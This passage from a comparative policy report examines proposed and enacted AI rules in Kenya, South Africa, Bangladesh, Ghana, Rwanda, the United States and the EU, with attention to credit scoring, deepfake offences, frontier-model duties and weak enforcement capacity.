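One advantage of the mismatch, which the law firms don't mention, is that the disclosure duty could apply to lenders before any minister wrote a high-risk list, because the duty doesn't depend on one. Under Brazil's Senate text, by contrast, a borrower has no right to an explanation if credit scoring stays off the list. Kenyan senators could have kept their bill's advantage by limiting the duty to systems that help make significant decisions about people.

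The bill has other drafting errors that would have caused trouble in court, though a committee could have corrected each of them quickly. The penalty clause sets punishments for offences "under section 34", but the offences are in section 35. Oraro describes the Commissioner's ethical guidelines as non-binding, yet contravening them would be a crime if it led to bias, discrimination or harm. The clause on automated decisions requires "a user" to offer human review, and the bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, so read literally, the duty falls on a rejected loan applicant as well as the lender.

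### A mobile loan in Nairobi

Kenyans often borrow through their phones. Latif explains that mobile lenders score applicants using their transactions, behaviour, social networks and device data. The score determines whether someone gets a loan and on what terms. The Central Bank of Kenya's 2022 rules for digital lenders acknowledge this practice but don't regulate how the algorithms decide.

Suppose a lending app marks down applicants from certain parts of Nairobi. Latif uses a similar example and notes that a postal address there correlates with race and income. The app is in the finance sector, so the bill would probably classify it as high-risk. But the classification depends on regulations, and until the minister issued them, the lender could argue that the high-risk duties hadn't started.

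If the app were on the list, the lender would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before using it. The lender would also have to make its decisions explainable and keep records for five years. The bill does not directly require the lender to compare refusal rates between neighbourhoods, although the Commissioner would have to write guidelines on detecting bias. The bill also lacks the EU Act's requirement that training data be representative, so a lender could keep the required records while using a badly chosen dataset.

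The bill also fails to divide compliance work between the companies involved. In Europe the provider documents the training data because it usually has them. Kenya's bill requires "a provider or deployer" to keep those records and doesn't say whether one company's compliance covers the other. According to *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (Ngugi, 2026), local developers, including lenders, often adapt open models that somebody else trained and can't produce the records. The EU and Brazilian texts at least require the original vendor to help, but in Kenya a small lender could face prosecution over documents held by a company in California.

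The breadth of "finance" makes this worse. The EU act's entry on credit leaves out business loans and fraud detection. Kenya's category could also cover a bookkeeping app, a savings cooperative's chatbot and a start-up that detects stolen phones used for payments. The minister could narrow the category, but investors would have to guess how. The bill offers regulatory sandboxes but doesn't reduce paperwork for small firms selling ordinary products.

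Large companies have less to fear from the fines. Onyango calculates that KSh 5 million is less than an hour's global revenue for the biggest AI firms and recommends fines of at least 2 percent of turnover. The committee thought the penalties too harsh, while Onyango thinks them too weak. Both can be right, because a flat maximum is a heavy penalty for a six-person lending app and a trivial one for a multinational. Kenya's drafters left out the EU's turnover-based fines and its lower limits for small firms. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to act with due diligence could also go to prison. That might worry a bank more than the fine, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the directors knew and failed to act.

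The rejected borrower would get little from either punishment. Latif notes that the bill gives the borrower no right to sue for damages. It also gives the AI Commissioner no express power to order compensation, although Kenya's data protection commissioner has that power and uses it often. The drafters appear to have copied much of the data protection office but left out this power, its most useful local feature.

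### Deepfakes before an election

Kenya holds a general election in August 2027, and the case for some rule on deepfakes is strong. *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (Orembo, 2026) describes fake videos of officials and explicit AI-generated images meant to silence female politicians and activists.

The bill would make it a crime to create or distribute AI-generated content that uses a person's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause "harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy". The maximum penalty is KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. The published clause does not mention intention, so it is broader than the offence Orembo describes, which requires an intention to deceive, defame or incite violence.

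Orembo mainly objects that the bill borrows the EU's risk levels without tying penalties to them. Someone who shared a satirical picture of a politician could receive the same sentence as someone who ran a banned surveillance system. The EU Act treats most such breaches as administrative matters and relaxes its labelling rules for evident satire. Kenya's bill has no exemption for satire, though a minister could create "exceptions for legitimate uses" by regulation, which would let politicians decide what satire about them is legal.

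Kenyan authorities have recently used existing law against critics. Police arrested Benson Ashiko in January 2025 for sharing a post that depicted President William Ruto's funeral. Prosecutors charged a student, David Mokaya, over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin, and a court acquitted him only in early 2026. Police also arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer, after she built a tool that helped people email objections to a parliamentary committee. As with the copies of Germany's NetzDG, officials who want to punish critics don't need an AI act, but a vague offence would give them another option.

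Kenya's courts can strike down vaguely worded speech laws. HapaKenya's *High Court declares 2 sections of the Cybercrimes Amendment Act as unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Justice Patricia Nyaundi struck down parts of a 2025 cybercrime law. One part punished messages likely to cause fear or to affect another person adversely, and according to Dawan Africa, she found the wording broad enough to criminalise protected speech. The AI bill's phrase "likely to cause harm" is open to much the same challenge. Judicial review gives Kenyans better protection than people have under Venezuela's hatred law, though it helps a student less if he waits more than a year for a verdict.

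### Too many regulators, too few specialists

Kenya already has regulators for data protection, communications, banking, insurance and capital markets. Latif objects that the bill doesn't specify whether the Commissioner would be their "partner or a competitor". The Commissioner could delegate powers to them but wouldn't have to. The advisory committee would include the data protection office, but no financial regulator would have a guaranteed seat.

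The AI Act relies on each EU state to fit the new duties into its existing institutions through national law. Kenya's drafters overlooked this, and a country that copies only the Act misses that national law. Kenya's bill has 37 clauses. According to the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Bill Digest* (2026), prepared for the Irish parliament, Ireland's bill to give effect to the Act has 139 sections and amends the laws on its central bank, communications regulator and consumer protection authority.

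Critics also doubt that Kenya has enough experts. TechCabal questions whether anyone with the master's degree and ten years' experience required of the Commissioner is readily available. The bill also requires ten years' experience of managing institutions. But the degree can be in law and the relevant experience in data protection or human rights, so the Commissioner needn't be an AI specialist, and finding a qualified candidate should be possible. Recruiting engineers who can test a lender's model would be harder, and Kenya's own AI strategy identifies a shortage of advanced AI experts, according to the International Science Council (2026).

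The bill's timing also drew criticism. While Nyamu was promoting it, the ICT ministry and KICTAnet, a Kenyan technology policy network, were consulting companies, researchers and civil society on a national AI policy, and Orembo feared the bill would get ahead of that process. She compares it with the Robotics Society of Kenya's 2023 bill, which would have made AI businesses register but stalled after technologists opposed it. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, similarly considers the 2026 bill a comparatively hard approach for a country at an early stage.

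### The case for passing it

Nyamu argued that Parliament wrote the existing laws before anyone foresaw what AI would do. "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it," she said in an interview quoted in The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*.

Three petitioners made a more detailed argument in the High Court a few weeks before the bill appeared. They asked the court to order the government to publish a national AI policy framework and to stop using high-risk AI in the meantime. They argued that the Data Protection Act has no specific rules on algorithmic discrimination and doesn't require impact assessments for high-risk AI, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. They named credit scoring, hiring and policing among the areas at risk. *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya* (Walter, 2026)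 reports that Judge Edward Muriithi agreed the case was urgent but refused to halt the systems before hearing the government. He set the hearing for 19 February, which turned out to be the day the bill was published.

The petitioners are right that Kenya has gaps, but existing law gives some protection. The bill's clause on automated decisions refers to the Data Protection Act for the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. In March 2026 the High Court suspended a system of automated traffic fines, a case that JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* treats as a test of due process. Such a system fines thousands of drivers, who all know they have been fined, but a borrower can't easily bring a similar case when she doesn't know that the lending app refuses her neighbours too.

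Onyango argued for fixing the bill instead of abandoning it. He proposed seven amendments, including larger fines, independent auditors, and jurisdiction over foreign systems that affect people in Kenya. He estimated that these would take three to six months, whereas a full redraft would leave AI unregulated for at least 18 to 24 months. Requiring independent auditors goes beyond what the EU requires for credit scoring, and Kenya would have to train the auditors. The rest of his argument is persuasive because most of the bill's faults were in the drafting.

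Onyango's case is weaker where he warns that Kenya could lose its "first-mover advantage" and presents the bill as a chance to lead Africa. Pritchett and colleagues thought this kind of prestige tempted governments into isomorphic mimicry. Onyango avoids this himself, since he advised against passing the bill as drafted, but a Senate that cared mainly about being first would have passed it.

### Did the Senate committee filter well?

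The committee had good reasons to stop the bill. It would have created crimes before anyone had defined the systems they covered, imposed duties on small lenders that they couldn't meet, and given prosecutors a broad speech offence a year before an election. Rejecting a borrowed law in committee does much less harm than discovering its faults in court. Dolowitz and Marsh count a decision not to copy as a lesson too, and the rejection suggests that at least some Kenyan legislators wanted more than the appearance of regulation.

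The reported reasons for stopping the bill, however, concern only the burden on developers and the missing national policy, not the lack of compensation for borrowers or the bill's effect on satirists. The complaint about fines is only partly convincing, because the maximum fine is the same as under the data protection law, where the average fine in 2024 was about a tenth of the maximum. The threat of prison was a better reason for concern. A committee that wanted to protect start-ups and borrowers could have removed the prison terms for paperwork offences, listed credit scoring by name, and given the Commissioner the power to order compensation.

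Waiting for a policy is reasonable if it leads to a better bill, but the government has been working on other parts of the problem. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described plans for a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law. In December, a government technical committee proposed a national framework against deepfakes and AI-enabled cyber threats (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). If the government turns those proposals into law first, Kenya, like India, will have binding rules on synthetic media before it has any on refused loans.

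## South Africa, Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda: planned regulators not yet in place

South Africa, Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda have promised AI regulators in national policies and strategies. These documents describe what a government plans to do but don't bind companies, whereas Kenya's bill would have given its AI commissioner legal powers. According to the latest reports, from April 2026, Ghana and Rwanda had not yet opened their AI offices, and Bangladesh's plan was a few months old. South Africa has since formally withdrawn its policy and is writing another.

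### South Africa's seven new bodies

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published the draft policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists seven bodies for the government to set up:

- a National AI Commission to coordinate policy
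- an AI Ethics Board to "enforce ethical governance"
- an AI Regulatory Authority to audit systems and issue certificates
- an ombudsperson's office where people could challenge AI decisions
- an insurance "superfund" to compensate people when it is hard to tell who is liable
- an AI Safety Institute to write safety guidelines
- a monitoring centre that would use AI to make public services more efficient

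In February, Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reported that the government had chosen to rely on existing sector regulators instead of a single AI regulator. The April draft kept those regulators and added the new bodies. Under the draft, the AI Regulatory Authority would audit a bank's credit-scoring model for fairness, the financial regulators would oversee AI in financial technology, and both the Ethics Board and the Human Rights Commission would deal with bias. A forum would help existing regulators coordinate, but its listed members did not include the new AI authority. Afriwise's *Speak Now or Forever Hold Your Peace* called the institutional design ambitious, "perhaps overly so".

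The timetable was a bigger problem. The government planned to introduce requirements for high-risk uses in the 2026/27 financial year, the same year it would start designing the institutions and looking for money to fund them. It was already late, because it had meant to finalise the policy in 2025/26 but the draft came out ten days after that financial year ended.

The draft took "some inspiration" from the EU's AI Act, mainly the idea of sorting systems by risk and regulating the riskiest strictly. It also named benchmarks from UNESCO, the OECD and the American standards agency NIST, and borrowed ideas for supporting start-ups from Singapore and Canada. The superfund was modelled on South Africa's own Road Accident Fund, which The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* describes as "embattled". Officials almost certainly knew that fund was troubled,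 so ignorance of foreign law isn't the only reason governments choose doubtful models. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) presumes that taxpayers would pay for the AI version.

### Credit scoring in Johannesburg

As written, the draft offered a refused borrower more protection than most laws and bills in other countries. It named credit scoring as a high-risk use and called for mandatory bias testing of "high-stakes" systems, which the Indian, Vietnamese, Peruvian and Kenyan texts don't clearly require of lenders. The lender would have had to tell her in plain language that an automated decision had affected her, and name someone accountable for the system. She could then have taken her case to the ombudsperson.

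But even if the government had adopted the policy, the lender would have been free to ignore all this, because the draft was only a basis for later regulations and possibly a law. Its wording was also loose. Lenders would have had to make their systems' outputs "sufficiently explainable", and DLA Piper asks what counts as sufficient and what penalties would follow a breach. The department said it had kept some wording open-ended so that industry and experts could help define the terms. That is a fair reason in a consultation paper, but the government still had to provide someone able to check compliance and a consequence for breaches, through bodies that had no budget.

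For now, the borrower has to rely on older law. South Africa's data protection act has a section on automated decisions, and the country's Information Regulator can enforce it.

### The invented references

According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April about problems with the draft, and the next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were to sources that didn't exist, probably made up by an AI tool. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April because the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a Government Gazette notice dated 12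 June made it official (ITWeb, 2026).

At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft. They hadn't disclosed this at the time. She also traced the fictitious references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. The committee's chair asked whether the references had come into South African policy from Chile. Jordan-Dyani wouldn't confirm this because the investigation was ongoing.

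If the Chilean explanation is right, this was an unusually literal case of uninformed transfer, in which officials copied a foreign document's references without looking them up. Whether or not it is right, nobody caught the invented references during drafting, internal review or Cabinet approval. Malatsi's testimony is better evidence of how little the department knew. When MPs asked whether the government had the ability to lead policy on AI, he replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

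The made-up journal article is poor evidence that the drafters misunderstood the EU's AI Act. The reference list is slightly better evidence, because it includes a 2020 European Commission white paper but not the Act itself. Even that is weak, since the draft describes the Act's risk levels correctly.

The false references also don't make the proposals wrong. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported that Malatsi told MPs few people had contested the substance before the scandal, although they had had only two weeks to do so. The objections about money, penalties and the number of new bodies would apply even if every reference were accurate. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the withdrawal raised questions about the state's ability to regulate AI. It is reasonable to ask those questions about the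 communications department, but its mistakes are weak evidence of how well the central bank could inspect a lender's model.

### The second attempt

Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to review the draft, led by Benjamin Rosman, a computer science professor at the University of the Witwatersrand. They are unpaid and had to declare conflicts of interest. They advise the minister, while the department does the drafting. One of their tasks is to recommend real sources to replace the fictitious ones. This could easily become a search for evidence to support positions the department has already taken, but the panel may also recommend removing a position.

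The schedule has slipped. In May the department planned to send a new draft to the Cabinet in November and publish it for comment in January 2027 (Reuters, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, 2026). By September Malatsi promised only that the Cabinet would have it by the end of the financial year (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). A month later, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) gave March 2027 as the Cabinet date, with public comment to follow.

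South Africa's parliament may start on an AI law before the government finishes rewriting its AI policy. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported on 24 November that a committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act could create powers and penalties that a policy can't. But the officials rewriting the policy told the same committee that they had no mandate to brief it, so MPs might have to begin without knowing what the policy will contain.

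### Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda

*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) describes similar gaps in other countries. Chowdhury and Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne. The table shows the position as they reported it on 29 April 2026.

| Country | Policy | What it promised | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
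| Bangladesh | Policy released in early 2026 | Seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems, an oversight committee with some of a court's powers | Specialist staff; government databases that can exchange data |
| Ghana | Strategy launched in October 2023, approved by the cabinet in February 2026 | A Responsible AI Office | The office |
| Rwanda | Policy approved in April 2023 | A Responsible AI Office | The office; most of the money, as of 2023 |
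| Indonesia | Strategy launched in 2020 | An AI ethics council | The council |

The account of Bangladesh is the most useful because Chowdhury and Das spent a decade in such bureaucracies. They explain that new regulators there start with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries. They expect the planned National Data Governance Authority to start with about a dozen people from the government's technology division, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. A lender in Dhaka could then file an impact assessment that looked complete, and nobody at the authority could tell whether its tests were sound. Pritchett and colleagues would call this premature load bearing. Chowdhury and Das are forecasting how a new policy will work, though, and Bangladesh could still hire specialists.

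Ghana had not opened its office by the end of April, but the cabinet had approved the strategy only about two months earlier, and few governments open an office that quickly. The longer delay came before approval, which took more than two years.

Rwanda expected its policy to cost US$76.5 million over five years and had raised US$1.2 million as of 2023, or less than 2 percent. It is a little unfair to compare the first months' fundraising with five years' costs, but the money raised was still only about 8 percent of an average year's costs of about US$15 million. Rwanda may have raised much more since then, so the figure is a poor guide to its finances today. The office is a better indicator, because it was still closed three years after the government approved the policy. Rwanda deserves some credit for publishing a cost, because the resources section of South Africa's draft gives no figures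 from which anyone could have calculated a shortfall.

Chowdhury and Das argue that the problem is structural, not a lack of political will. They cite the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries. On its measure of how well states can put AI rules into practice, middle-income countries trail high-income ones by more than 40 percentage points. The index can't show the cause of this gap, because a government that could afford a small AI office but chose to spend the money elsewhere would also score badly.

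### Who wrote the policies?

Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Neither sells AI systems, so neither has an obvious commercial reason to weaken the rules. But they may recommend institutions that suit a richer state, then leave before anyone has to pay the inspectors. Pritchett and colleagues also pointed out that donors find it easier to count a new policy than a working regulator.

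Chowdhury and Das think the advisers have real expertise and don't claim that either organisation insisted on a particular structure. Ghana and Rwanda both promised a "Responsible AI Office", which suggests a common source. But Bangladesh had the same two advisers and planned seven bodies, so at least some of the ambition was probably its own.

Companies raise a different concern because they can profit from the advice they give. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew explicitly on a report by Google, which sells cloud services. The report recommended "cloud-first" adoption, meaning that organisations should rent computing power online before they consider buying their own. Google also committed US$2.1 million to developing the strategy, according to the journal Just Security, which Chowdhury and Das cite. They treat this as a case of companies helping to write their own regulation.

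Google had a conflict of interest, but that alone does not show capture, in which a company gets a government to serve the company's interests at the public's expense. A government can take a company's advice because the advice is good, and renting computers is often sensible for a country with few data centres. Advice on where to buy computing power is also different from a rule about what Google may do. The case for capture would be much stronger if Nigeria had dropped a safety duty at Google's request, or if officials had rejected a better option to keep Google's money.

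The department behind South Africa's draft received 32 submissions on an earlier framework. The draft's reference list names Microsoft, Huawei and the mobile operators' association GSMA among the contributors, alongside the Information Regulator and a university centre for child law. The draft recommended partnerships with international cloud providers, but it also recorded "a contrary view", that reliance on foreign infrastructure could compromise sensitive South African data, and called for investment at home. The companies' involvement looks more like advice than capture, because the public could see who had contributed and the department didn't simply adopt the position that suited the cloud companies. However, the list doesn't show which submission shaped which recommendation.

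### Does the plan have to come first?

Defenders of these policies can reply that every regulator starts as a plan, and that these are still at an early stage. South Africa's department called its draft "a point of departure". A finance ministry won't fund an office that nobody has proposed, and donors usually want a costed proposal. Europe also adopted its AI Act before most member states had chosen their authorities.

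Rwanda offers some evidence for this. Its policy concentrates on a few practical problems, such as access to healthcare and farm productivity. The state has also invested in what AI needs, including internet connections, which suggests that it is interested in more than appearances. The share of people using the internet rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent by 2024. Kigali also hosted the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, the first time it met in Africa.

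The internet figures support only part of the argument. The rise is measured from 2020, three years before Rwanda approved its AI policy, so the policy can't explain all of it. Internet connections also help people use AI, whereas a regulator needs engineers and legal powers. But the figures do suggest that the Rwandan state can carry out a large project when it makes one a priority, which makes it harder to blame the missing office on weak capacity alone.

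Indonesia shows how long the early stage can last. Its ethics council didn't exist six years after the strategy that called for it, and in the meantime the government introduced facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework. A planned council does nothing for the people whose faces the police scan. Chowdhury and Das add that such a policy can also do harm, by letting citizens believe they are protected and letting governments "appear AI-ready", which is close to isomorphic mimicry. Making governments look ready seems the greater danger, because few borrowers read national AI strategies but ministers often cite them.

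Chowdhury and Das don't want countries to wait. They recommend government databases that can exchange data, training for civil servants before the state deploys AI, a focus on two or three sectors, and one well-funded regulator with real authority. Most of this is persuasive, although a country with a strong central bank might do better to let the bank handle lending cases than to create a new regulator for them. Starting small would also cost less. Rwanda's US$76.5 million estimate covered its whole policy, so the government could open a small Responsible AI Office without waiting for the full amount.

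## US rules and rules for the most powerful models

Most of the laws and plans so far concern AI that local banks, employers and public bodies use. California and the EU have also written rules for the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States or China, so a legislature elsewhere that copies the rules may be unable to enforce them.

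### What the United States offers to copy

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and state laws. The best-known guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, was published in 2023 by NIST, the federal standards agency. It advises organisations on how to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the framework treats a system as safe if, under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger human life, health, property or the environment. It defines security and accuracy separately, which helps engineers decide what a test should measure.

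The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so a bank in Accra could adopt it without waiting for parliament, but it has no penalties. A parliament that copied it into a statute would still have to decide who must follow it, who checks compliance and what the penalties are.

Some states have gone further, and Colorado's 2024 AI law was the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start date in 2025, so anyone who copied it then had no enforcement record to learn from.

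California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which the law defines, roughly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

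SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own published plans. It doesn't set a safety standard for models or give the state power to test them. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act in 2026 and found further gaps in incident reporting, according to Schwab and colleagues. For example, developers don't have to report near misses, and nobody has to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The law also doesn't help people who are wrongly refused a loan by a scoring model, because that harm falls far short of a catastrophe.

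The federal government has opposed many state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal law to override them. Overriding a state statute takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, not just an executive order, and Schwab and colleagues still listed SB 53 as binding law in August 2026. But SB 53 may not last, which matters to any legislature that wants to copy it.

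### Two traces of American drafting

Clear borrowings from the United States are harder to find than borrowings from Europe. One possible example is a bill filed in the Philippine House of Representatives in 2023, which proposed an "AI bill of rights" that included protection from unsafe and ineffective systems and from algorithmic discrimination. These protections correspond to the first two principles of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which President Biden's White House published in 2022.

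The Philippine bill's name and wording are close enough to the Blueprint's to suggest emulation. But the Blueprint was explicitly non-binding, while the bill would create legal rights, so a borrower in Manila might gain a right that the Blueprint never gave a borrower in Chicago. Because the White House wrote principles for organisations to aim at, Philippine legislators would have to add tests, inspectors and penalties themselves.

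The other trace is the threshold of 10^26 operations in South Korea's 2026 decree on AI. SB 53 uses the same threshold, and a Biden executive order used it before either of them. The match suggests a common source but doesn't prove one. Korea also added conditions to the threshold. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model above it must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity before the Korean duties apply. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, although the developer can argue otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally have extra duties in Europe but not in Korea or California.

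Korea is not in the Global South, but its decree is a useful warning to drafters who are. The same threshold covers different models depending on the conditions around it, even though it looks like the easiest part of a foreign law to copy because it is a single figure.

### Pressure against digital rules

Washington also influences foreign technology law by objecting to it. The clearest recent case is Brazil's bill on digital markets, a competition measure, not an AI safety law. la diaria's *En un triunfo para el gobierno de Lula* (2026) explains that it would let a regulator order large platforms to change how they offer their products. For instance, an online shop might have to stop favouring its own goods in search results. The bill resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026). The Rio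 Times reports that it could apply to Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, all of them American.

In July 2026 twenty Republican members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the US Trade Representative and called the bill discriminatory (IstoÉ, *EUA criticam lei digital brasileira*, 2026). They wanted it included in trade talks with Brazil, according to Neves's *Republicanos pressionam Trump a reagir contra projeto brasileiro que regula big techs* (2026). They sent the letter on the day the United States announced 25 percent tariffs on Brazilian goods (Jornal de Brasília, *Republicanos dos EUA pedem pressão sobre Brasil*, 2026).

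Brazil's government then hesitated. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) reported on 3 August that the government had paused the bill because of tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying. *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* (Silva, 2026), published the same morning, reported that the bill had survived but would apply to fewer companies. In November the US government was still calling the rules a trade barrier, according to *House to vote on Big Tech rules* (Ribeiro, 2026). The Chamber of Deputies nevertheless passed the bill by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December, and it now goes to the Senate.

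American pressure probably delayed the bill and may have helped narrow it, but nobody can separate its effect from the effect of the companies' lobbying. This reverses the coercion that Dolowitz and Marsh described, because a stronger government was pressing a weaker one not to copy rules from elsewhere.

How much US pressure an AI rule attracts depends on which companies it covers. A duty to test credit-scoring software falls mostly on local banks, so the US government has little reason to object. A duty on frontier developers, however neutral its wording, would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies and would be easy to call discriminatory. Even Brazil, with its large market, took months to get its competition bill through one house. A country with a smaller market and more dependence on American trade would find such pressure harder to resist.

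### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses such as credit scoring. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). The developer must also assess and reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office can request information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the market.

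| | California's SB 53 | EU duties on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Without undue delay |
| Official testing | No power to test | The AI Office can evaluate models |
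| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Its safety and security chapter covers dangers such as major accidents, loss of human control over a system, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes tests of "human uplift", which measure how much a model adds to what someone could already do. It also commits developers not to proceed with a model if the risks are unacceptable.

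The code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign when it came out. Signatories can use the code to show compliance with the Act, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised standard gives a developer a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every company. A parliament that copied the Act's articles without the code would require developers to evaluate their models but give them hardly any instructions on how to do it.

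Even in Europe, the arrangement depends on a young institution, the AI Office. Iradukunda, an analyst whose 2025 work Schwab and colleagues draw on, thinks the office has too few resources for its mandate, so developers may end up leading the code's implementation. To get some of the expertise it lacks, the office has contracted METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, to help assess the risk of losing control of them.

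### Where nobody builds the model

If Peru copied these duties, they would bind only foreign firms, because no Peruvian company trains a model near either threshold. Those firms might have users in Peru but no office, staff or bank account there, so a Peruvian court could fine a developer in San Francisco without being able to collect.

One remedy is to require a local presence, as Vietnam's law already does for foreign providers of some high-risk systems. In July 2026 a Nigerian Senate committee held a hearing on a bill that would make social media platforms open offices in the country, partly to improve regulatory oversight (allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026)). If a company has a local office, officials can summon its staff and seize its assets. But the government can also threaten those staff when it wants a critic's post removed, which was the danger with the copies of Germany's NetzDG.

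Testing would be difficult too. A Peruvian regulator could buy ordinary access to a model and check whether it answers dangerous questions in Spanish or Quechua. It would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model's training, its unreleased versions or the developer's own test results. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators describe this access as inconsistent and say they often get days instead of weeks. A new Peruvian regulator would have little chance of getting better access.

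Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models thoroughly. But a regulator that found a serious fault couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

If a developer ignored the law, a government could block its service. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021 and lifted the ban after the company agreed to conditions that included setting up a legal entity in the country. The ban shows that a large country can make a foreign company respond, but it also had drawbacks. Millions of Nigerians lost the service, and the dispute had begun when Twitter deleted a post by the president. Blocking a widely used AI model would also hurt local companies that had built products on it.

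A government has more influence as a customer. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, suppliers must meet testing requirements before officials use their systems, and again after a major update. A ministry in Lima could ask for the same test results and buy from another supplier if it didn't get them. This covers only what the state buys, but a company that wants the contract has a reason to provide the results.

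Iradukunda suggests relying on Europe for enforcement. A country could keep its own database of serious incidents, classify them by the EU code's kinds of harm, and share them with the AI Office, which has the power to act against a developer. This seems a much better use of five engineers in Nairobi than trying to supervise OpenAI directly. But the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda, as Iradukunda acknowledges. The AI Office might not treat a failure that affects only Swahili speakers as urgent.

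Anton Leicht, a critic of middle powers' AI policies, goes further and argues that their attempts to constrain frontier developers through domestic law were always marginal and are now counterproductive. He thinks they should govern how people use models instead. He is largely right about enforcement. His argument is weaker for harms that depend on how the developer trains a model, such as sexual images of children, because the model can already produce them by the time a local deployer gets it.

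### The survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer regulate general-purpose AI. The sample includes the EU and seven Global South countries (Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa), but not Vietnam. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read official primary texts and recorded each provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used no secondary sources, recorded a gap only after completing a predefined search, and asked outside experts to check the results.

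The researchers found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 provisions. Only 85 provisions (22 percent) were in binding law, 44 of them in the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

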